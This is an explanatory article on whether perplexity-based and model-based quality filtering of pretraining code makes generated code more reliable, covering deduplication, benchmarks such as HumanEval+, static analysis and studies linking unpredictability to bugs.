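# Whether filtering pretraining code by perplexity or model-based scores makes generated code more reliable

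## What do code filters do, and what counts as reliable code?

Code filtering means discarding some of the source code collected for a language model before training the model on it. Models learn to write programs mainly from a pretraining corpus, the large body of text and code that developers use in the first and longest stage of training. Most of the code in it comes from public repositories, which contain well-kept libraries as well as abandoned coursework, machine-generated boilerplate and programs with security holes. A quality filter is any procedure for choosing which of these files to keep. Perplexity filtering drops files whose text a language model predicts badly, while model-based filtering drops files to which a trained model gives a low grade. Developers hope that such filters will produce a model that writes better programs. People can easily take "better" to mean "more reliable",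 a term with several meanings that each need their own measurement.

### Learning from code by predicting it

A language model processes a file as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as `return`, a bracket or part of a variable name. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. This objective has no term for whether the code works, so training reinforces a common mistake as much as an equally common correct idiom.

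In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) concluded that a model with this objective writes code as similar as possible to its training code. It rarely copies that code. In a study they cite, fewer than 0.1 per cent of outputs matched training snippets, and those matches were expressions common throughout the language. The model mostly picks up habits, such as which library to call for a job or whether to close a file after opening it. When Chen and colleagues put subtle bugs into the prompt, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also asked for correct code, and the gap widened with model size. A plausible reason is that sloppy code tends to follow sloppy code in public repositories, and a good predictor reproduces that pattern.

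So there is reason to care what the corpus contains, though training data is only one cause of faulty output. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, lists training data alongside model architecture, prompting and other factors.

### One file on its way into the corpus

Suppose a public repository contains a Python file with the following function, adapted from an example in *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano et al., 2025).

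```python
def hash_(listing_id):
    """Create a hashed column from the vehicle's listing id."""
    return hashlib.md5(str(listing_id).encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

The function uses MD5 to turn a car advertisement's number into a fixed-length fingerprint. MD5 is an old hash function, and attackers can construct two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

Dataset builders collect code almost indiscriminately before they filter it. *The Stack v3*, an open collection, holds more than 110 terabytes of source code from 224 million GitHub repositories in 770 languages before its makers select among near-duplicates or filter for quality. For *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from about 192 million repositories and kept only the latest version of each one's default branch. If a programmer had fixed a bug on that branch before the download, the buggy version could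 enter the corpus only from another repository.

The next step is to remove duplicates, which are common because programmers copy and fork each other's work. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenCoder* that nearly 75 per cent of the files they had gathered were exact copies of others. They computed a fingerprint of every file and, among identical ones, kept the copy with the most stars and the latest commit. To find near-copies, they cut each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and used MinHash to compress these into a short signature. The more two signatures agree, the more runs the two files share. This removed a further 6 per cent. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a more recent model, also describes most of the duplicates its pipeline removes as exact copies. If forty repositories contain the MD5 file, deduplication reduces how often the pattern occurs in training,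 but it doesn't assess whether the pattern is good.

Simple rules then remove files that are hardly code. For most source languages, Tu and colleagues require at least 30 characters and two lines, and they reject files that are more than half numbers. Several of their cleaning profiles also scan the first 1,000 characters for markers such as "do not edit" or "generated by", which removed about 137 million files. To catch minified code, which a tool has squeezed into a few very long lines, they reject files with any line over 1,000 characters or an average line length over 100. Chen and colleagues used the same two limits in 2021, when their rules cut 179 gigabytes of Python to 159. Huang and colleagues use over 130 rules, some of them specific to one language, such as a check on how often a C file uses `goto`.

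The thresholds in such rules are conventions that vary between pipelines. By default, the tool described in NVIDIA's *Code Filtering* keeps files of 10 to 20,000 lines in which at least a quarter of the characters are letters and the comment-to-code ratio is between 0.01 and 0.85. If the MD5 function were alone in its file, its length alone would lead NVIDIA's defaults to discard it, but it would pass the two-line minimum set by Tu and colleagues. Tu and colleagues say their initial content checks test whether a file is usable text, not whether it compiles or is correct. Their initial screening left 7.8 billion file records, cleaning reduced that to 7.1 billion, and removing near-duplicates and some data files reduced it to just under 4 billion.

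A syntax check is the first step that tests a file as code. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) ran Python's `compile()` function over a corpus that others had already cleaned with simple rules. About one file in ten failed, which cut the corpus from roughly 41 million files to 37 million. The check shows only that a file follows Python's grammar. A file that imports a library that no longer exists will still compile, and so will the MD5 file.

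The quality filter runs only after these steps. In ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025), deduplication and the syntax check had already removed about 98 per cent of the raw volume. The developers then graded each remaining file with a trained model, called a quality scorer, and dropped the lowest tenth. Other teams remove a larger share. Instead of a trained model, Fujii and colleagues used pylint, a program that checks Python against coding conventions and gives a mark out of ten, and they discarded every file that scored below 7.0. Together with a penalty for overlong comments, this removed 34.3 per cent of the files that had passed the syntax check. The MD5 function is short, has a description and uses a standard library in the standard way, so there is no obvious reason why a filter that rewards predictable or tidy code would drop it.

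### Passing tests, parsing, and being free of hidden faults

The most common meaning of reliable generated code is that it passes tests. Chen and colleagues created the benchmark that made this the norm, HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. They wrote the problems by hand because public repositories already contain solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and a handful of unit tests then check the function that the model writes. The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, the experimenter draws n attempts per problem, counts the c attempts that pass, and averages this quantity over the problems:

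pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt. On HumanEval one problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a gain of one or two points amounts to two or three problems.

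A second standard benchmark, MBPP, has 974 short Python tasks with three tests each, so few that wrong programs can pass. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how many wrong programs pass HumanEval's tests. For every HumanEval problem, they had ChatGPT write difficult inputs and altered these automatically to get about a thousand more. Then they ran each generated function and a reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs. Their version, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original. GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent. One function that passed the original tests but failed the new ones was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, but the output happened to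 be sorted for the original test inputs. They also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, including a date checker that rejects 31 December 1999.

These additions come from a framework called EvalPlus, which also supplies MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 35 times as many tests as the original, according to *DolphCoder* (2024). Pretraining research still uses both HumanEval and MBPP, for instance in *daVinci-LLM* (2026). Even the stricter versions only compare outputs with a reference solution on inputs that the reference solution accepts, so they don't test other inputs that an attacker could send.

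A weaker requirement is that generated code should parse and run. Parsing is easy to check at scale because it needs no tests. Improta and colleagues counted syntax errors in 551,641 generated functions and reported them separately from pass@1, which they measured on only HumanEval's 164 problems. Whether code runs is harder to measure outside a benchmark, because a typical function depends on other files, installed libraries and a caller. For this reason, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human-written and AI-generated code, does not run the code.

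By the strictest definition, reliable code is free of bugs and insecure patterns that tests miss. Researchers usually look for these with a static analyser, a program that searches code for known kinds of fault without running it. Improta and colleagues used Semgrep, which matches code against a library of patterns, with 686 rules for Python. Of these, 582 concern security and only 37 concern correctness. The flagged-issue rate is the share of generated functions in which the analyser finds at least one problem.

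The MD5 function shows how this measure can differ from pass@1. A model that Improta and colleagues had trained further on ordinary GitHub code wrote the function when asked for a hashed column. It does what was requested and would pass a test that checks for a consistent hash, but Semgrep flags it as a use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm and recommends SHA-256 instead.

A flag does not prove a fault. If the program uses the hash only as a label, MD5 does little harm. If the hash is meant to conceal the listing number, SHA-256 would hardly help, since anyone could hash every plausible number and compare. The analyser's pattern matches the call to MD5 but not its purpose. Within those limits, Semgrep's reports were accurate. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of them by hand and judged 97.75 per cent to be true. That check measured false alarms, not how many faults the rules missed.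 *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* lists runtime behaviour and context-specific errors among the things static analysis leaves out.

The rate of flagged issues also depends heavily on the analyser. Improta and colleagues found problems in about 5 per cent of the human-written functions they examined, whereas an earlier team using pylint reported 39 to 97 per cent for three other datasets. Much of the difference came from warnings about indentation and long lines. Rates are therefore comparable only between models checked with the same analyser and rules.

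### What has to be true for filtering to work

The claim that filtering makes generated code more reliable depends on three conditions. The filter must remove faulty code, not just unusual or untidy code. A model trained without that code must write fewer faults than one trained with it. And the filter must not remove so much other useful code that the model gets worse in some other way.

*Seed-Coder* includes a Python function that is meant to describe a temperature in words. The function has a detailed description, clear names and a regular structure, but it is wrong in several places. The message "Freezing" appears only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, and a temperature of 35 produces both "Normal" and "Hot". *Seed-Coder* uses the function to argue that rules based on human judgement overlook such errors. Any filter that judges code by its appearance could also miss them,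 including one that uses a model.

Removing faulty files may also leave faults in the generated code. Some of Codex's errors look more like limits in its ability than patterns copied from its training data. Chen and colleagues describe it applying operations to the wrong variables when a request mentions many variables, and it is hard to see which files one would delete to fix that. Filtering is more likely to help with an insecure default such as MD5, because the model has a working alternative and the training data influences which one it picks.

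*Seed-Coder* reports dropping only the lowest-scoring tenth of files to balance quality and diversity. It notes that a short file containing only calls to a library may look worthless but still teach a model how to use that library. Huang and colleagues similarly set their thresholds to try to remove harmful files without changing the overall make-up of the corpus.

To test whether filtering makes generated code more reliable, an experimenter would need to count faults in the discarded files and in programs written by two models, one trained with those files and one without, and also compare the models' general ability. Most studies measure only pass@1. Fujii and colleagues judged each filtering step for their code corpus by HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores, and Tu and colleagues compared their corpora on EvalPlus and on a benchmark with the same kind of problem in other programming languages.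 Improta and colleagues similarly criticize the earlier work they survey on cleaning training data for measuring functional correctness but not security or maintainability. A rise in pass@1 is good evidence that a model solves more short, well-specified problems, but the model may still use MD5 hashing as often as before.

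## Can perplexity tell good code from bad?

Perplexity filtering treats predictability as a sign of quality. It requires no tests, labels or definition of a bug, so developers can apply it to any corpus they have the compute to score. It will remove faulty code only if that code is harder to predict than sound code, by a large enough margin to affect the score of a whole file.

### Calculating perplexity for one line

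For a file of N tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to token xₜ after processing the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Dividing by N keeps long files from scoring worse just because they are long. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, give the two extremes. If the model gives every token a probability of one, the perplexity is 1. If it always spreads its probability evenly over its whole vocabulary, the perplexity equals the size of that vocabulary.

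Take the call `hashlib.md5(text)`, similar to the one in the MD5 function from the previous section, and suppose that it consists of six tokens with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|
| `hashlib` | 1/4 | 2 |
| `.` | 1 | 0 |
| `md5` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `(` | 1 | 0 |
| `text` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `)` | 1 | 0 |

A real model would give the punctuation a probability slightly less than 1. The bits add up to 6, or 1 per token on average, so the perplexity is 2¹ = 2. This means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Studies of bugs usually report the average number of bits, called entropy, instead of perplexity. The two always rank files in the same order.

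If we replace `md5` with `sha256`, the function that Semgrep recommends, and the model gives it a probability of 1/4, the total rises to 7 bits and the perplexity to about 2.24. With `blake2b`, another modern hash function, at a probability of 1/64, the perplexity is about 3.56. The insecure call has the lowest perplexity of the three because, in this example, programmers use it most often.

### From a score to a filter

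To build the filter, a developer first chooses a reference model, which supplies the probabilities. The kind that needs the least compute is an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of a token by counting how often it followed the previous n − 1 tokens in some training text. KenLM is a fast and popular implementation. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) uses a five-token KenLM model trained on web pages, then sorts its examples by perplexity and drops those with the highest values. A five-token model predicts each token from only the previous four, which gives it little information in source code, where a variable's definition may be fifty lines above its use. Neural reference models can use hundreds or thousands of earlier tokens.

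Neural models take far more compute to run. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, spent 216 GPU-hours filtering a 6-billion-token corpus with a neural model of 137 million parameters. Training this reference model took 160 hours and scoring the corpus took 56. At that rate, scoring a trillion tokens would take over 9,000 GPU-hours. Larger reference models need even more compute, though they may rank data better. *When Less is More* (2023) compared reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters on general text. Models trained on data chosen with the largest reached a perplexity 2.2 per cent better than the best result with the smallest.

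A file's perplexity depends on the model and the context length as well as on the code. Kotti and colleagues found that perplexity fell when the model could use more preceding tokens. They also found that related models, such as those in the Llama 3 family, gave similar results across programming languages, while unrelated models often disagreed. A perplexity of 5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it and how much context it used.

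Finally, the developer sets a threshold and discards the files beyond it. Some filters remove only files with high perplexity, while others also remove those with low perplexity. In *SynthCoder*, a project on code completion, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) removed the 5 per cent of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5 per cent with the highest. They reasoned that a model has already learned the most predictable examples, while the least predictable ones are unlike its earlier training data and more often contain errors. They scored the data separately for each of their two base models, so the two training sets differ. They used this data late in training, to teach the models to fill in missing pieces of code. The argument about already learned examples suits that stage better than pretraining from scratch, where the new model hasn't learned anything yet.

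In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) also filtered by perplexity, discarding documents that scored below 7 or above 325. They applied these thresholds to 105 billion tokens of text, such as books and research papers, and 15 billion tokens of material about code, such as tutorials, library documentation and GitHub issues. They measured perplexity with a KenLM model trained on English web pages, which would be poorly suited to judging C++. For the 76 billion tokens of source code and Markdown files, they instead used rules on line length, file extension and the share of letters and digits. The rules were looser for files with many forks. Lines could average up to 140 characters in a file with more than 25 forks, but had to average below 100 in a file with fewer than 10.

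Other published recipes for source code also rely on rules. *Granite Code Models* (2024) lists four, including a minimum share of alphabetic characters and a size range for JSON and YAML files. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus, combines rules from two earlier datasets. It used perplexity to evaluate the rules rather than to filter the code, measuring how well a trained model predicted code such as HumanEval, and the combined rules did better than one set alone. There is therefore little experience with filtering pretraining code by perplexity, and much of the case for it comes from work on ordinary text.

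### What lies at the two ends

Text that appears in thousands of repositories, such as licence headers, is very easy to predict, so including it can greatly lower a file's perplexity. Suppose a file has 100 tokens of code at 3 bits each, preceded by a 200-token licence that the model predicts almost perfectly. The code alone has a perplexity of 8, but the whole file averages about 1 bit per token and has a perplexity of about 2, whatever the quality of the code. Kotti and colleagues removed licence headers, along with copyright and author notices, before taking any measurements.

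Boilerplate and near-copies also have low perplexity, for the same reason. Removing low-perplexity code repeats deduplication to the extent that it removes copies, and it may also remove plain, conventional code. A filter that removes only high-perplexity code can instead keep repetitive junk. Seo and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models often assign low perplexity to such text, because a repeating pattern is easy to continue.

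A good deal of code with high perplexity works. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) scored 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, all of which had passed their tests. A small group had extremely high perplexity, and these programs contained enormous integers or very long strings that the contestants had hard-coded. Borg and colleagues dropped about 5 per cent of the scores as outliers before their analysis. A filter with SynthCoder's upper threshold would have removed about as many working programs. Ordinary repositories contain similar material, such as tables of physical constants or test data, in which each digit is hard to predict from the one before.

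Minified code probably also has high perplexity, since minifiers replace meaningful names with single letters. Much of it never reaches a perplexity filter, because the line-length rules described in the previous section remove it first.

Perplexity also depends on the programming language. Kotti and colleagues measured 1,008 files, 72 from each of 14 languages, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Perl, R and C++ had the highest perplexity, and C#, Java and Ruby were among the lowest. Perplexity was also high for Perl and low for Java with eight other models. Kotti and colleagues found no sign that the amount of training data in each language explained the ranking. A single threshold for a mixed corpus will therefore remove a larger share of the Perl than of the Java, even if the programs are equally good. Setting a separate threshold for each language would avoid this, but a filter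 could still penalise commented code, because comments raised perplexity in most of the languages.

Filtering by perplexity may also discard unusual but correct algorithms. In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model may give a better score to a subtly wrong solution spread over several readable lines than to a correct but dense one-liner. The score is an average over tokens, and the tokens in the wrong version can all be familiar.

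Perplexity also seems to have little to do with how maintainable code is. Borg and colleagues describe it as orthogonal to CodeHealth, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that drops when a file has problems such as deeply nested logic or overlong functions. When they asked several models to restructure the 5,000 programs without changing their behaviour, CodeHealth was better than perplexity at predicting which programs the models would break. Perplexity does not identify the files that most improve a model on a given task either, according to *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026).

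### Are buggy lines harder to predict?

The best evidence linking perplexity to bugs is a decade old. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016), in *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code*, studied 7,139 bug fixes in ten open-source Java projects. They counted a line as buggy if a programmer later changed or deleted it in a bug fix, and used the version history to find that line in monthly snapshots of the project. To score a file, they trained an n-gram model on all the other files in the same snapshot. The model also used token sequences from the file itself, since programmers repeat themselves within a file.

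Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits per token and other lines 5.34, which correspond to perplexities of about 74 and 41. The difference is real but small compared with the spread among lines. Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.26. If both groups followed a bell curve, a random buggy line would be harder to predict than a random clean line about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

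Ray and colleagues suspected that their method of labelling lines made the effect look smaller, because programmers often make unrelated changes in the same commit as a fix. When they looked only at fixes that removed a single line, which made up 15 per cent of all fixes, the gap grew to about 2 bits and d to 0.61. Fixing a bug also tended to make the code more predictable. In one example from Netty, a networking library, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the same file used `trySuccess` three times in similar places. Correcting the call reduced the line's entropy from 5.96 to 1.34 bits.

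The same study found that bugs programmers fixed within nine months were much harder to predict than bugs that lasted longer. For bugs that survived more than two years, the fix didn't necessarily lower the entropy. A pretraining corpus usually contains one snapshot of each repository, and a bug that lasts for years is far more likely to be in that snapshot than one that lasts a week. The bugs in the corpus are therefore disproportionately the ones that perplexity is worst at finding.

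Later work confirms the correlation but casts doubt on the explanation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness*, used several collections of bugs, in different programming languages, whose creators had already removed unrelated changes. Buggy lines were again often less predictable than clean ones. But the corrected lines were on average just as unpredictable as the buggy ones, except for bugs that involved checks. Inserting bugs into code didn't make it significantly less predictable either. When Jiang and colleagues flagged lines as buggy based on unpredictability alone, fewer than one in a hundred actually were.

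These results may arise because programmers make more mistakes in unusual code, and the code remains unusual after they correct it. A perplexity filter would then remove the difficult parts of programming whether or not the code is correct. The two studies disagree about whether a fix makes code more predictable. Cleaner data can't fully explain the disagreement, because Ray and colleagues found the largest drop in unpredictability in the smallest fixes, which should contain the fewest unrelated changes. Both studies found that the overall link between bugs and unpredictability is weak.

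Modern language models predict code much better than n-gram models, so they might distinguish buggy lines from correct ones more clearly. Yang and colleagues tested three of them, InCoder, StarCoder and Code Llama, on Defects4J, a collection of documented bugs in Java projects. They measured how predictable a line was from the code before and after it. An existing bug-finding tool first picked six or ten suspicious lines, and the models' scores then reordered them. Across 395 bugs, the number with a faulty line among the top five suggestions rose from 94 to 145.

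*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that most correct programs have a lower perplexity than their buggy versions. At each position, the study compared the probability of the token the programmer wrote with that of the token the model rated most likely, and used the largest gaps to guess which line contained the bug. The guess was right for about 82 per cent of programs in one test set and 53 per cent in another.

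These results are respectable, but the tasks are much easier than filtering. In both studies, the researchers already knew that a program contained a bug, and the model only had to help locate it. The lines came from the same program, so they shared a language, a style and a subject. A filter has to compare a Perl script with a Java class from another project, without knowing whether either contains a bug. Yang and colleagues reject the idea that predictable code is correct, and say models should complement traditional tools.

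### Why faulty files pass the filter

Even a bug that is hard to predict barely changes a file's score. Suppose the bug makes one line of a 200-line file 2 bits less predictable, as in the single-line fixes studied by Ray and colleagues. If the file's entropy is the average over its lines, it rises by 0.01 bits, and the perplexity by about 0.7 per cent. The licence header in the earlier example changed the perplexity by a factor of four.

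A file's average entropy can still help find bugs. Ray and colleagues also ranked whole files by average entropy, to see whether programmers who inspected the least predictable files first would find more bugs. When the programmers could inspect only 5 per cent of the code, this ranking did 30 per cent better than one standard statistical method, based on data such as the number of developers and past bugs, and about 4 per cent worse than another. When they could inspect 20 per cent, both methods did clearly better than entropy. The very highest scores therefore carry some signal, at least within a single project and with a model trained on that project's other files, but a filter for a pretraining corpus has neither advantage.

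Bugs that are common in public code may not raise perplexity at all, because the reference model learned from code that contains the same mistakes and so predicts them well. In another example that Ray and colleagues take from Netty, a programmer copied an error message about the maximum header size from elsewhere and forgot to change the variable, so the message printed `maxChunkSize` instead of `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line was familiar and had an entropy of 2.70 bits, while the corrected line had 8.45 because it was new to the project. A filter that compared the two versions would have kept the faulty one.

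A better reference model wouldn't necessarily help, since a model that predicts public code more accurately also predicts its common mistakes more accurately. Context can make the problem worse, because models such as Codex tend to follow sloppy code with more sloppy code. If a file uses MD5 throughout, the model may give the first call a somewhat low probability, but it will predict the tenth with near certainty, so the repetition improves the file's score.

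Perplexity filtering can do only a limited amount to make generated code more reliable, because a model is most likely to reproduce faults that appear often in its training data, and a perplexity filter is least likely to remove those. The filter is more likely to remove one-off mistakes, but a model has less opportunity to learn them.

### Training on code selected by perplexity

Even if the filter misses most bugs, a model might still write better programs after training on the files that remain. The best-known training experiments are in *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner et al., 2024). As Seo and colleagues describe them, the filter uses a small reference model of the same general type as the model being trained, and the best results came from keeping half of the corpus. The benchmarks tested general ability, covering world knowledge, common sense, language understanding, reading comprehension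 and symbolic problem solving. One of the corpora was Dolma, which consists mostly of web pages.

Seo and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on part of Dolma, about 13 per cent of which is code. They trained one model on a random half of the data and another on the half with the least extreme perplexity. At 1.5 billion parameters, the filter raised the average score from 5.78 to 8.22, on a scale where random guessing scores zero, but lowered the score for symbolic problem solving from 13.22 to 7.91. A smaller model showed a similar drop. Seo and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed small but valuable portions of the corpus, such as mathematics and code. A developer who wants a model that can program would be mistaken to filter a general corpus by perplexity without treating the code separately.

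Their own alternative replaces the reference model with the frequency of each token in the corpus. For each document, they calculate the average of the logarithms of its tokens' frequencies and the standard deviation of the frequencies themselves. They discard documents far from the median on either measure. The idea is that well-formed English has a fairly stable mix of common words such as "the" and rarer words that carry the content, and that something similar holds for code.

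Counting is so fast that filtering 6 billion tokens took about 15 minutes on ordinary processors, and frequencies from 1 per cent of the corpus led to nearly the same choices. When Seo and colleagues flagged the most extreme 10 per cent of documents, the average-frequency measure and perplexity agreed on nearly half of them. The method is also biased against text that is rare in the corpus. When a corpus had 1 per cent as much Chinese text as English, the filter flagged nearly all of the Chinese, but above 20 per cent it flagged no more than expected by chance. It would presumably also flag too much of a rare programming language in a corpus of mostly Python.

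The test on code used GitHub files from the Pile, an older open dataset. From 6 billion tokens, Seo and colleagues selected 3 billion at random, by perplexity or by word frequency, and trained a large and a small model on each selection. The average scores on six benchmarks were as follows:

| Selection | 1.5 billion parameters | 137 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.51 | 10.15 |
| Perplexity | 11.21 | 9.82 |
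| Word frequency | 12.03 | 12.19 |

Perplexity filtering raised the larger model's average score and slightly lowered the smaller one's, while filtering by word frequency raised both. The gains were narrow, however. About four fifths of the larger model's gain from perplexity filtering came from a single benchmark, in which the model has to close a sequence of brackets correctly. More than half of the smaller model's gain from word frequency came from a set of arithmetic word problems, on which Seo and colleagues describe all the models as close to random guessing.

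Of the six benchmarks, three test mathematics, one tests brackets, one tests made-up operators and one tests the behaviour of simple algorithms. None requires the model to write a program. Seo and colleagues didn't run HumanEval or MBPP on these models or check any generated code for bugs or insecure patterns. Yu and colleagues did test their models' code, using pass@1 among other measures, but the ablations they highlight concern other parts of their method, so the effect of the 5 per cent cuts is unknown. None of these experiments measured whether perplexity filtering reduces faults in generated programs, and neither did those of Ankner and colleagues, as Seo and colleagues describe them.

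Filtering by word frequency did better on average than filtering by perplexity in this test, for both model sizes, even though it ignores the order of tokens. It gives `end - start` and `start - end` the same score, although at most one of them can correctly compute a duration. It also can't detect swapped arguments or a check in the wrong place. If the improvement is more than noise, it probably comes from removing files that are barely code, not from removing code with bugs.

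## How does a model grade code, and what does it throw out?

Model-based filtering grades code on quality rather than predictability. A developer can describe good code to a large language model in ordinary words and ask for a grade, without writing rules for things like line length. If the description includes correctness, the filter could in principle remove familiar-looking faults that perplexity filtering misses. Whether it does depends on the instructions and on how well a smaller model can reproduce the large model's judgements.

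### From a sample of grades to a whole corpus

A large model can grade every file, but this takes a lot of compute. Fujii and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model, grade 20.8 million Python files. Its answers averaged 1,271 tokens, and its inputs 836. They estimate that this took 19,477 H100 GPU-hours, or about 3.4 GPU-seconds per file. At that rate, grading the 575 million Python files that Tu and colleagues had left after deduplication would take about 540,000 GPU-hours.

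Most developers therefore use the large model, usually called the annotator model, only on a sample. It grades perhaps a few hundred thousand files according to written instructions. The developers then train a much smaller model, the quality scorer, to predict the grades. They run the scorer over the whole corpus and discard the files that score below a threshold.

He and colleagues point out that this shifts the cost of judging quality without eliminating it. Their example is DataMan, a system for grading training documents. Its developers checked their grading prompt on only 20 documents, then spent $13,858 on grades for 35,700. The scorer they trained was about 80 per cent accurate.

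### What Seed-Coder's annotator looks for

*Seed-Coder* includes the full grading prompt, which other teams have since reused. ByteDance's developers randomly sampled 222,066 files in 21 languages. Python had the most files, 26,924, and most of the other languages had about 10,000 each. DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a general-purpose chat model, wrote a short assessment of each file and then graded it. The developers kept only the grade.

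The prompt lists fifteen criteria under four headings. Readability covers comments, function descriptions, formatting and names. Modularity means dividing the work into short functions that each have a clear job. Clarity mostly means avoiding clutter, such as repeated code, leftover debugging messages and large blocks of disabled code. Reusability covers whether the functions are complete, easy to use in another project and free of large amounts of embedded data.

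Before applying these criteria, the annotator has to give a zero to any file that consists mostly of configuration or data, contains almost no logic, or comes from a code generator. It grades all other files from 1 to 10.

Only one of the fifteen criteria, the absence of syntax or logical errors, directly concerns whether the program is right. It is listed under reusability. The developers had already removed files with syntax errors, so in practice it covers only logical errors. No criterion mentions security. The MD5 function has a description and a single clear job, and it would lose marks for its choice of hash only if the annotator counted that as a logical error.

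To choose an annotator, the developers compared grades from DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the more specialised DeepSeek-Coder-33B and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The three models gave similar grades but disagreed slightly about which files deserved a zero. This suggests the prompt is clear enough for different models to apply it in the same way. It is weaker evidence that the grades are right, because all three could miss the same mistakes.

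### How closely the scorer matches the annotator

ByteDance's developers built the scorer from a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters, which they gave an output layer that produces a single number. They trained it to predict the grade of each file in the sample. Because it produced a numerical grade rather than "keep" or "discard", they could choose the threshold later.

They then compared the scorer's predictions with DeepSeek-V2-Chat's grades on 1,178 test files, using two measures of error. The first is the mean absolute error:

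MAE = (1/N) · Σ |ŷⱼ − yⱼ|

Here yⱼ is the annotator's grade for file j, ŷⱼ is the scorer's prediction and N is the number of files. The result was 0.91, so a typical prediction was off by slightly less than one grade.

This average can hide large errors on rare grades. The second measure therefore calculates the mean error separately for each grade and then averages the eleven results:

cMAE = (1/11) · Σᵢ (mean of |ŷⱼ − i| over the files with grade i), for i = 0 to 10

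Suppose 90 of 100 test files have a grade of 7 and the other ten have a grade of 0. The scorer is off by 0.5 on each file graded 7 and by 4 on each file graded 0. The ordinary mean error is only 0.85. Averaging the mean errors for the two grades gives 2.25, because the ten files graded 0 then count as much as the 90 graded 7.

For the real scorer, the second measure was 1.37. This is higher than 0.91, so the scorer must have been less accurate on the rarer grades. *Seed-Coder* concludes that the scorer is reliable but acknowledges that it still has trouble identifying files that deserve a zero. This weakness matters because the filter removes only the lowest tenth, so a data file with a predicted grade of 4 would probably stay in the corpus.

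The scorer also graded files in 89 languages after training on only 21 of them. Both measures compare its scores with those of the annotator, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, rather than with a record of which programs work, so a scorer with no measured error would still miss every fault the annotator missed.

Tu and colleagues used the same prompt with a different annotator, gpt-oss-20b, and built a scorer that treats zeros separately. They first convert each file into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises its content. From this, a small network estimates p₀, the probability that the file deserves a zero, and nine further probabilities, q₁ to q₉. Each qⱼ is the probability that the grade is above j, assuming that it isn't zero. The predicted grade is

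s = (1 − p₀) · (1 + q₁ + q₂ + … + q₉)

If the nine probabilities add up to 5 and p₀ is 0.1, the file scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A neatly formatted configuration file might have the same nine probabilities but a p₀ of 0.9, which would give it a score of 0.6. Tu and colleagues discard files that score below 3, so they would keep the first file and drop the second.

### Other definitions of good code

Grading code for training became well known through phi-1, a small Microsoft model from 2023. Its developers wanted code with educational value, meaning code that would help someone learn to program. According to *Arctic-SnowCoder* (Wei, Han and Samdani, 2024), the scorer was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its input was an embedding from CodeGen, an existing code model. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* credits phi's ratings with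 finding well-structured, thoroughly annotated code.

Stack-Edu applies a similar idea to fifteen programming languages. According to Fujii and colleagues, its developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 500,000 code fragments from 0 to 5 for educational and structural quality. They then trained a separate classifier for each language and kept files with a predicted grade of at least 3. This reduced the dataset from about 450 billion tokens to 125 billion.

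For most languages, Stack-Edu's classifiers had an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision, the share of kept files that the annotator would have kept, with recall, the share of files the annotator would have kept that the classifier keeps. If precision and recall were both 0.7, three in ten of the kept files would fall short of the annotator's standard, and the classifier would miss three in ten of the files that met it. Fujii and colleagues point out that the files left after discarding low-scoring ones still have problems, such as missing context and inconsistent names.

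Wei and colleagues object that earlier work overemphasised educational value and so favoured models that do well on simple exercises. They trained their own classifier to distinguish good examples from random files in their corpus. The good examples were 220,000 synthetic code files that others had published as high quality and 80,000 programming requests with answers. Their embedding model accepts only 512 tokens at a time and most files are longer, so they scored the top, middle and bottom of each file and averaged the results.

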